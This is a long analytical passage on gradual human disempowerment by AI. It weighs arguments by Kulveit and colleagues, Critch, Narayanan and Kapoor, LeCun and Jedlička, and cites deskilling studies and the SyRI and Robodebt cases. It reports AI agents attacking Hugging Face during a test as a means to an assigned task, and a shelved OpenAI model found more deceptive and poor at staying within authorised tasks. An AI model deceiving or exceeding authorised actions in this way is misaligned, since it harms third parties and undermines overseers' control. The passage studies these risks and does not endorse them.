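Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition drives all three versions. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading one company to slow down would likewise change little. The variants clarify the mechanism without making it more probable, since Critch chose the ending of each. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that led to extinction.

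### Control that comes from being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) turned these stories into a general argument with six claims. The first is that large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees this. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken and the results may drift away from what people want. AI may also follow harmful incentives more effectively than people do, so a business that profits from addiction would get better at causing it. Since these systems affect one another, a failure in one can make the others worse. If enough of them drift together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes,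 and may struggle to stay alive.

The argument depends heavily on the difference between explicit and implicit control. People exercise explicit control when they set out to steer something, for example by voting, going on strike or refusing to buy from a company. Implicit control comes from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas all find the work worth doing, and because the customer has money, usually from doing work that somebody else wants. The economy serves human tastes because people do the work and the buying, even though none of them is trying to make it do so. Similarly, a dictator who never holds an election still needs police officers who turn up and obey.

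A country could therefore keep its elections and consumer rights while its people lost most of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. The nearest examples are states that fund themselves with oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. How far these cases apply to AI depends on people's bargaining power, meaning what they could still withhold.

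The opening claim can be challenged. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy issues and found that when a majority of Americans disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. If explicit control is already that weak, people have less of it to lose. But this is little reason for optimism, because the same institutions would have to notice and correct a gradual shift of control to machines. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that people have some influence over present systems and that AI could remove it, not that those systems are just or satisfy everyone.

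They also distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable and even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, which resembles what Bales calls disenfranchisement. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, which is closer to what he calls incapacitation and domination. The case for the relative form is stronger, because the absolute form also requires machine-run institutions to take things that people need.

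### The economy

The simplest reason for a firm to delegate decisions to AI systems is that its competitors do. If the systems make better and faster decisions about investment, suppliers and prices, a firm that insists on close human oversight will lose business. AI systems are also easier to add than human experts, who take years to train. A firm can copy a system for the cost of the computers that run it, and the copies work day and night.

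Regulation can give employers a further reason to choose AI. An employer who hires a person has to follow minimum pay and safety rules and make social security contributions, while Kulveit and colleagues found few equivalent rules or costs for AI systems. They also expect people to stop investing in skills that machines may soon replace. Suppose a hospital believes that software will read its scans within ten years. It then has less reason to train radiologists, and students have less reason to apply. Ten years later, the hospital has too few radiologists and needs the software, even if it turned out worse than expected.

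A hypothetical example shows how small a competitive advantage is enough. Two firms each have half of a market. One lets an AI system choose suppliers, set prices and approve orders. The other uses the same system but has a manager sign off every decision. The delay costs it some business, so the delegating firm's sales grow by 5% a year relative to its own. After t years, the share of the market held by the firm that keeps human sign-off is

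1 ÷ (1 + 1.05ᵗ).

That share is about 27% after 20 years and 8% after 50. If the number of decisions is proportional to sales, people approve half of the market's decisions at the start and about one in twelve after 50 years. Nobody chose to remove people from the market's decisions. One firm kept its rule throughout, and the other decided only about its own orders.

If the delegating firm grew by 8% a year, the other would still grow by nearly 3% a year and be about four times its original size after 50 years. It would still shrink relative to the delegating firm, which is a small-scale example of relative disempowerment. Its managers might not notice a crisis and could reasonably be pleased with the results.

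The example's main assumptions are that the gap stays constant for fifty years and that no common rule binds the two firms. If the gap closed after ten years, the firm with human sign-off would keep about 38% of the market. That firm might even grow faster than its rival if its managers caught enough expensive mistakes. The gap could also widen if AI systems improved while managers stayed equally slow. A law that required sign-off from both firms would remove the gap and leave each with half of the market. The example also leaves out customers who prefer human judgement and owners who change their minds. The owners of the shrinking firm would probably drop the sign-off rule long before their share reached 8%, which would take people out of decisions sooner. Competition can therefore select against human decisions without anybody intending it, but only evidence from real markets could show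 how large the gap is or which firm it favours.

Kulveit and colleagues think such an economy could look healthy by the usual measures. Output might grow quickly while more and more of it went to AI operations, such as building computing centres. The absolute form would require something more, such as AI-run businesses outbidding people for land and energy, or markets no longer supplying necessities to customers with little money. Whether people would have money depends on ownership, taxes and wages as well as on who makes the decisions.

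### Culture

A piece of culture, such as a recipe or a custom, lasts only if people adopt it and pass it on, so one that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. This limit is weak, since plenty of harmful ideologies have lasted for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove it because AI systems can create, select and pass on ideas themselves. A movement might then survive even if it destroyed its human followers.

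People have ordinary reasons to hand over control. An AI companion is patient at any hour, and an AI tutor can fit a lesson to one pupil. Once much of the conversation in a field runs through such systems, avoiding them cuts a person off from the field, as avoiding lawyers would cut someone off from the courts. AI can also test which messages hold people's attention, and do so faster than a society can learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues note that people took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and more persuasive versions may leave less time to adapt.

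Their example of a pattern that machines reproduce is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training material for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so Sydney is weak evidence for a culture that can continue without people, but it shows that a pattern can pass from one company's model to another's without any engineer intending it.

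Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists are producing remarkable work and reaching wider audiences than before, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human culture might similarly flourish while having less and less effect on how the wider society develops. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems might steer people so effectively that most individuals would become a resource in disputes they could no longer follow.

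Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that culture is the most dangerous of these domains because people may not notice its loss. People know when they have lost a job, but those whose wants have changed experience only the new wants and may never feel a loss. This is a real problem for any remedy that waits for people to complain. But it also makes the claim hard to test, because contentment would count as evidence of capture. Sahoo's view that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections rests on a single book chapter from 2014. People also notice some cultural harm while it is happening, as the long public argument about social media shows.

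### The state

A government needs people to staff its offices, enforce its laws, fight its wars and, usually, pay taxes. Each need gives people some power over it. Security forces are the clearest example. A ruler can't mistreat the families of soldiers and police officers too badly, because the forces might overthrow the government or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can also refuse an order. An AI system that reliably followed orders would remove both limits, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

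The legal system depends on people in a less obvious way. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply rules, and citizens can often understand the law well enough to dispute a decision. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to draft and interpret more legislation, which could make it longer and more complicated. Citizens might then need an AI system's help to understand what the law requires, and politicians might need it to understand what they are voting for.

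Governments would have reasons for each of these steps. A state that kept human officers in charge of every weapon might fear one that did not. Automated offices could work faster and more cheaply, and wouldn't take bribes. Citizens might welcome the results, since crime could fall and services improve. In the relative form, elections would continue but matter less, because officials would depend on advice they could not check. In the absolute form, the state would pursue its own survival and treat its citizens as a threat to manage.

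Another paper by Sahoo, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), describes how governments could lose the ability to reverse course. In its account, once a machine can decide quickly, officials see human deliberation as wasteful and bypass it. The experts who did it leave, and the next decision is harder to make without the machine. Rebuilding the expertise would cost money that is also needed for urgent problems. Sahoo's simulation puts the point of no return 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 years with some safeguards. Those dates should carry little weight because they follow from the model's assumptions about institutions that don't exist yet. The mechanism is more plausible, since a ministry that dismissed its tax inspectors could not replace them in a month.

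### How the defences weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and public opinion can work against people as easily as for them, so people can't count on the state to restrain the economy or on public opinion to restrain the state. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. Firms that profit from delegation to AI could do the same, and each success would give them more money for the next campaign.

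But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the tobacco example also supports the optimist. The restrictions came about because doctors, officials and voters were somewhat independent of the industry. The argument for gradual disempowerment holds only if that independence shrinks too, which is why Kulveit and colleagues look at all three systems together.

They also warn that fixing one problem can make another worse. If machines replaced most paid work, a government could support people with money from AI profits. People would then depend on the government for income, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. If the government protected people from manipulative AI by controlling what they could see, it would also gain power over what they believed about its own conduct. Giving voters more direct power would guard against this, but it would also let AI systems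 affect policy by influencing what voters believed.

Competition between countries makes a common defence harder. In Critch's version with banks that adapt, governments demand detailed reports from automated companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. This argument has the same weakness as the example of the two firms, because countries can sign treaties and restrict trade with those that undercut them.

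Some defences might still work, but a remedy can't be judged by its effect on one system alone. For example, a payment scheme that keeps everyone fed might prevent absolute disempowerment but deepen relative disempowerment.

### How much people have already delegated

Using AI is different from delegating a decision to it. A lawyer who asks AI for a draft contract and then edits it is using a tool. A shop that lets software reorder stock has delegated, because the software's choice takes effect unless somebody steps in. The same product can be used in both ways. Software that ranks job applicants is a tool if a recruiter reads every application, but it decides the outcome for any applicants whose applications nobody reads.

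Most figures on AI adoption don't separate the two. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues judged that individuals still guided most economic activity and had delegated only a small share of economic choices, to algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics. Trading is the clearest case of delegation, since the algorithms buy and sell within limits that people set. A recommendation system chooses what shoppers see first but leaves the purchase to them.

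Businesses have since handed over longer tasks. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic's Economic Index reported that 77% of sampled use by businesses that build its models into their own software was automation, in which the user hands over a task rather than working through it with the model. The figure was about half for people using its chat app. The sample covers one company's customers, and much of the work was coding, so the figures measure delegated tasks rather than consequential decisions. They suggest that firms delegate more readily than individuals, which would fit the argument from competition, although firms may just have more routine work to hand over.

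Governments delegated important decisions to computers before modern AI existed. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that began in the mid-2010s, computers compared the income that benefit claimants had reported with averages from their annual tax records. The government sent out debt notices without the checks that staff had previously made. It pursued hundreds of thousands of people before it accepted that the method was unlawful and agreed to refund them. The software did only simple arithmetic, which shows that officials will let even simple systems make decisions. But the people it harmed could still go to court, and the government could still end the scheme. Robodebt is therefore evidence that institutions delegate too readily, but also that they can take back control.

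CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), which brought gradual disempowerment to a mainstream audience in October, opens with the remark that big technology companies seem to release a new AI assistant almost daily, and names Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's dots. These releases show that people could delegate more to AI, but not how much they have delegated so far. Delegating shopping would matter because it is one of the main ways people exercise explicit control over the economy. If assistants came to choose most purchases, firms would have more reason to appeal to the assistants than to the people paying.

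Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures of delegation, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount of money these systems spend without supervision, and the role of AI in legal processes and policy. Tracking these measures over several years would help distinguish a transfer of decisions to AI from greater use of AI as a tool. The share of decisions would need a careful definition, because a manager who approves everything unread would still formally count as the decision-maker.

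### Why aligning each system may not be enough

Much research on AI safety tries to make each system do what its operator wants. The example of the two firms shows why this might not solve the problem. Even if both firms' systems follow instructions perfectly, the delegating firm's system still decides faster, and the firm that keeps human sign-off still shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that society can drift away from what people want even while every AI system does what its operator asked. The operators are mostly firms and governments, which ask for profit, security or efficiency because their circumstances reward them for it.

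Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) presents its problems as the most important ones if researchers fail to make AI systems that try to do what people want. Critch, like Kulveit and colleagues, expects serious trouble even if researchers succeed. The disagreement affects what people should work on now, because that success would remove most of the danger only on Christiano's view.

An optimist can question how harm would arise if every system were aligned. A fully automated firm with aligned AI would still serve its shareholders. It could warn them that they were losing control, and it wouldn't spend their money on things they didn't want. If automated industry began to use up drinking water, the shareholders would learn of it early and could order the firm to stop.

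This reply works for harms that one owner can prevent, but it is weaker for harms that come from competition. A firm that stopped using the water would lose business to rivals that continued, so its shareholders might see the danger but be unable to prevent it. People who owned no shares would have no aligned firm working for them. A system can also only follow the goal it is given. If a police force asked for fewer reported crimes, the system might reduce the number of reports without reducing crime.

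But aligned AI could also make cooperation easier. Rival firms or states could use it to find terms that suit them all and to check that everyone keeps to the agreement. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests at machine speed. Much of the dispute therefore depends on timing. Alignment may be nearly enough if AI helps people bargain collectively before competition has removed them from important decisions. After that, the people with a reason to object may no longer have the power to force a change.

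Kulveit and colleagues favour requiring human oversight of critical decisions, speeding up democratic procedures, and making AI output understandable to people. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. A rule that made both firms keep human sign-off would preserve their equal shares, but either firm could gain by quietly breaking it, and the gain would grow as the machines improved. If only one country adopted the rule, its firms would be at a disadvantage against foreign ones. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though they believe people can still intervene.

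## The view that people would stay in charge

Kulveit and colleagues want a plan because they doubt that society would stop the loss of human control on its own. People who expect humans to stay in charge think the researchers underrate how much AI systems are already held back by the institutions that adopt them, the engineers who set their goals and the public that can refuse them.

### Capability and power

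The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for institutions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They use the title phrase to describe present AI, predict its future and recommend how to treat it. They foresee a future in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025, people and organisations still hold most of the control, and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI.

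Narayanan and Kapoor's central step is to separate capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, from power, which is the ability to change its surroundings. A program might plan a hospital's staffing better than any administrator, but it can't move a nurse to another ward until the hospital connects it to the rota and tells staff to follow it. They also object to comparing AI with an unaided human brain, because people owe most of their abilities to tools, including AI. They think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

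A new capability reaches society in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use them, and then organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limits. The follow-up essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Even an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory would not change a hospital's procedures or a country's licensing laws.

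Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this needs no scientific breakthrough. A bank, for instance, can let a system prepare payments but give it no means of sending them, so the system can't empty an account by itself, whatever its aims are. They point out that someone could accept their argument about slow adoption and reject this one.

The safety argument is easier to challenge than the other one, because slow adoption protects people only from systems that somebody has to adopt. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during a test, which is hard to reconcile with the guide's statement that risks arise when AI is deployed and not when it is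 developed.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who have largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment. They could answer that letting hundreds of agents reach the internet is a kind of deployment, and that ordinary security would have contained them. METR thinks OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, which supports this answer. But controls work only if people use them, and OpenAI, one of the most expert companies in the world, had switched the filters off.

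An AI system could also get around institutions by persuasion. If it could talk officials into giving it access, it would turn its capability into power without anyone having planned it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, capability and power are still different things, but the difference protects people much less.

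The technology publisher O'Reilly ran a sympathetic response that raises the problem of scale. A prejudiced employer used to need a person to reject each applicant, but a machine can repeat one bad decision faster and more often than any office could. Institutions may therefore have less time to notice the problem than they had with earlier technologies.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan argues that the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, makes future effects unlike past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The journalist Derek Thompson admires the 2025 essay and accepts its account of slow effects on jobs. But he also asks what follows if it is wrong, and argues that AI's unforeseen abilities justify unusually strong government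 action.

A larger weakness is that if institutions decide how far AI spreads, they can also decide to delegate to it, and competition gives them reasons to do so. The guide calls the normal-technology view as much a prescription as a prediction, and the prescription needs capable governments. Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over emergency restrictions on AI companies. But they admit that resilience requires legislation, funding and coordination, which the US government isn't known for. Their argument gives good reason to expect that people will have many chances to keep control, but less reason to expect that they will take them.

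### Goals that engineers set

Yann LeCun expects machines to become more intelligent than people but to remain subordinate, because people will set their goals. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. In their view, humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank, and engineers have no need to build it into a machine. LeCun also points out that people often direct others who are smarter than they are, as many heads of laboratories do.

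He described a design to match in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The machine uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, gives each predicted result a cost, and carries out the plan with the lowest total. Some of the costs are built in, and the machine can't change them. In simplified form,

total cost = task cost + safeguard cost.

Suppose a household robot fetching coffee chooses the route with the lowest total penalty. A short route that brushes past a toddler has a task penalty of 2 and a safeguard penalty of 50. A longer route has a task penalty of 5 and breaks no safeguard, so the robot takes it. A more intelligent robot would be better at finding plans with a low total penalty, so if the design works, it would also be better at respecting its safeguards.

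In a 2019 online debate with LeCun, Russell objected that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun replied that this is a danger only if the robot's makers give it a goal without safeguards, which would be very foolish. He also said that engineers would correct a badly chosen goal as they correct other faults.

This safeguard can fail because it penalises only the results the machine predicts. If the robot's model misses a toddler behind the sofa, the safeguard adds no penalty to the short route. Engineers can describe a collision fairly precisely, but a safeguard against misleading overseers would have to recognise every way of misleading them. A planner that searches hard for the best-scoring plans will tend to find those that its safeguards wrongly allow. More intelligence could therefore make the machine better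 both at respecting its limits and at evading them.

Today's leading systems don't work this way, which is partly why LeCun has long criticised language models. What happened at OpenAI therefore doesn't refute his design. But it does count against the general claim that people stay in charge because they set the goals, since OpenAI set the task and the agents chose to attack another company as a means to it. Until someone builds and tests a highly capable system of the kind LeCun describes, his argument is about what engineers could do.

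It also matters whose goals the machines serve. Obedient machines serve whoever controls them, such as a firm or the commander of an army. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which every system does what its operator asks. LeCun could be entirely right that machines will stay subordinate, and almost all of their argument would still hold, because his view mainly addresses the fear of takeover.

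### Conflict and refusal

Ordinary people play little part in either of these arguments. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences gives them a larger one in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). The paper examines the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many moderate harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both contain only feedback that makes the danger worse. For example, lost influence leads to more delegation, which leads to more lost influence. Neither includes feedback that counteracts the danger, as a thermostat turns the heating down when a room warms up.

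Jedlička traces this to technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. His criticism is slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do propose remedies and mention revolt, though mainly to suggest that AI-equipped security forces could hold it off. But their forecast doesn't account for these remedies, so most of his objection stands.

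He then describes several social mechanisms that could change the outcome. One is interpretation. People act on what they believe about a situation, and their actions can make the belief true. For example, depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Similarly, public anger about layoffs depends less on whether AI caused them than on whether people blame AI.

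Beliefs can then lead to organised action. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar action in hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects countermobilisation, in which employees and firms that earn their income from AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" and defend the technology against "anti-AI radicals".

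Other mechanisms are institutional. Early choices can commit a society for generations, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. Countries also differ in how they regulate AI and how well they protect people who lose their jobs. Jedlička therefore doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to produce the "global and permanent" loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

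Finally, AI may enter close relationships. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak but offered touch and warmth. People with such attachments might defend AI systems. Others might feel that an artificial carer or tutor was limiting their freedom and push back to restore it, a response psychologists call reactance.

Only some of these mechanisms would slow a loss of control. Early commitments can make a bad choice harder to undo, and attachment and loyalist lobbying could speed up delegation. The list is better evidence of a turbulent future than of a safe one, and Jedlička himself mainly claims that more futures are possible than the gradual scenarios allow.

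He calls the most extreme reaction a *social singularity*. Writers use "technological singularity" for a threshold in AI development, often an intelligence explosion. A social singularity is a break in society that people bring about because they expect that threshold, and it can happen before the threshold arrives or even prevent it. The reaction has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and slow regulation don't qualify. A forecast of superintelligence could therefore prove wrong because people responded by preventing it. But people have less reason to resist superintelligence if they believe it is inevitable, and O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders for presenting it that way.

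Events in autumn 2026 fit parts of this account. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) writes that safety fears took over public debate about AI in September, after the Hugging Face attack and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher. In November the education writer Audrey Watters criticised the "normal" label and argued for refusal in a talk titled *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). By then the attack had led to inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual states. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list these inquiries in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* and warn that talk of rogue agents could hinder them by hiding what the company decided. This illustrates Jedlička's point about interpretation, since the story people accept affects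 whom they hold responsible.

The gradual scenarios describe less friction than this. But Sinha counts at least one such surge a year since 2023, which suggests that the earlier ones faded without changing much.

People can also resist and lose. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order or fix a society's path permanently, and that people might lose control of superior AI for good. A defender of the gradual view can add that strikes and riots work best when employers and rulers need the people taking part, and AI may reduce that need. Jedlička's account gives no probabilities, and it is consistent with either a sudden revolt after quiet decades or no revolt at all. It is a good reason to distrust a scenario in which nobody fights back, but it can't show that those who fought back could still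 take back what they had delegated.

### When a loss becomes permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Delegation to a machine does not meet this definition by itself, because people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the machine, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

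If people have little influence today, that is weak evidence that they have lost it permanently. In one tax office, software might settle every return while the former inspectors still work there and could take over next month. People in that office make almost no decisions, but the loss is easy to reverse. In another office, inspectors might sign every decision but no longer know how to assess a return without the software. They appear to have more influence, but they are much closer to losing it permanently.

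A minister may have the legal right to switch off the software that balances a power grid, but if doing so would black out the country, the right gives the minister little control. To tell whether they could realistically take a decision back, people need to know what happened when somebody tried.

### Systems that people withdrew

The Dutch government used a system called System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for welfare fraud and similar offences. Under rules adopted in 2014, it could combine up to 17 categories of personal data, such as work, benefits, housing and debts, and flag people for investigation. Authorities used it in a handful of projects, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups sued, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life, in part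 because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

The victory was limited, because the court did not forbid governments from linking data to search for fraud. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law, which critics called "Super SyRI", on data sharing between public bodies and private partners. People who take back control of a decision may have to defend that control again a few years later.

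Australia's Robodebt did far more damage before it ended. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging people's income to calculate debts would need a change in the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal also ruled against the method in individual cases. The department did not appeal, so the rulings applied only to those cases and the debt notices continued. Litigation that the government could not settle quietly forced the change. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and days later it conceded in the Federal Court that one claimant's debt was unlawful. It announced refunds of A$721 million in May 2020 and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

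These cases show that courts can end a delegation even when the government resists. But this can be slow. Robodebt's automated notices continued for more than three years while officials had good reason to know that they were unlawful. Both systems were also simple. SyRI compared records, and Robodebt did arithmetic that a claimant's lawyer could repeat by hand. Neither could argue against being shut down, and no essential service stopped when officials switched it off. Staff had checked incomes before Robodebt and still knew how to do it. We can therefore learn little from these cases about systems that do what no available person can do, or that thousands of other organisations rely on.

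OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a much more capable system, in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

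As far as is known, nobody outside OpenAI forced this decision, although the company was under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. The decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up a planned release for safety reasons even under strong competition, which an explanation based only on competitive pressure would not predict. But OpenAI withheld the model before customers had delegated anything to it, so nobody had to relearn a task or rebuild an office. The company also had other models to sell. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among that period's new models. The delay lasted weeks. OpenAI also set the standard and applied it to itself, so the company could relax that standard.

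### What people forget

Taking a decision back from an AI is much harder when the people who used to make it have lost the skill. The clearest recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors there still did some examinations without the AI, and the study compared unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

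They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate was 28.4% in 795 examinations before and 22.4% in 648 examinations after, a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At those rates, doctors working without AI would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per thousand examined. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

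The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. The patients before and after were different people, and the doctors' workload may have changed. The measurements cover only a few months, so they can't show whether the decline would have continued, or how quickly the doctors would have recovered if the centres had removed the AI. The result is a warning that unaided performance can slip early, even among experts, but other centres need to repeat the study before anyone relies on the exact size of the fall.

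Research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' skills at scanning the instruments and handling the controls were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If this holds elsewhere, people may lose the ability to judge a situation before they lose the ability to carry out a procedure. This is a concern because taking back a consequential decision depends mostly on judgement.

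People may also never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one, and they were not significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code. The sample was small and the quiz came soon after the task, so the experiment doesn't show how using AI affects learning over a career.

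Good design can reduce the loss of skill. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested different chatbots with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students during mathematics practice. In a later exam without chatbots, students who had used an ordinary one did 17% worse than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, without revealing the answers, largely removed the harm. But avoiding skill loss takes deliberate effort, and a firm that only counts finished work has little reason to make that effort.

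A simple calculation shows how a decision can become irreversible without anyone choosing that. Suppose an agency has 40 trained assessors when it hands their work to a machine. It hires no replacements, and 10% of those who remain leave each year. After t years it has

40 × 0.9ᵗ

assessors left, or about 24 after five years and 14 after ten. If the agency needs at least 15 people to run the service without the machine, its chance of a quick reversal disappears in the tenth year. Nothing visible happens on that date. The machine works as well as it did the day before, and the agency's legal power to withdraw it is unchanged. The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that assessors who stay keep all their skill, and the Polish results suggest they might not.

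A cheap remedy would be for the agency to train two new assessors every year and give them real cases to practise on. On the same figures, the number would then level off at about 18 to 20 and never fall below 15. The hard part is persuading an organisation to keep paying for skills it hopes never to need. Aviation has moved towards more practice of this kind. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions, because it had found an increase in manual flying errors.

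### What makes reversal possible

Robodebt ended in circumstances that favoured reversal. Staff could still check incomes, the older method of asking for payslips and bank statements still worked, and courts had the authority to make the government stop. The department also had no rivals that would need to be bound by the same rule, so it could stop sending unlawful notices without losing business. Ending the scheme still took years, largely because the people who knew about the problem were not the people who could order a stop.

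A missing condition can be hard to replace. People who can do the task also need the means to do it, so retired inspectors are of little use if the office has scrapped its paper files and keeps every record inside the machine. A working alternative may just be another machine. An agency that replaces one company's model with another's no longer depends on the first company, but people still don't make the decision. The switch can still be worth making, particularly if the first model was deceptive, as long as nobody thinks it restores human control.

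To stay in charge, people need the practical means to use their authority. The Hague court could rule on SyRI without understanding every detail because the system's lack of openness was part of the legal problem. A court asked to withdraw a system that runs a port would want to know what would happen to the port without it, and the only experts able to explain that might work for the port or the system's supplier. Laws that require human oversight can help keep some of that knowledge in the public sector, but they can't restore it quickly once it is lost.

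OpenAI's decision tested the condition about competitors least. A company loses some sales if it shelves a model for a few weeks, but it could lose its place in the market if it does so for two years. A hospital that went back to reading scans without AI would face a milder version of this problem if insurers sent patients to faster hospitals nearby. A rule that bound all competitors would protect both, but a government can impose one far more easily on its own hospitals than on AI developers and armies, whose main rivals are abroad.

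## Whether people should decide when machines decide better

Trained staff, working alternatives and common rules can help people keep consequential decisions, but they cost money and sometimes lead to deaths. It is hardest to judge whether they are worthwhile when the machine really does decide better. This section therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that the machine has no hidden aims and makes fewer mistakes than people, by the measures people normally use.

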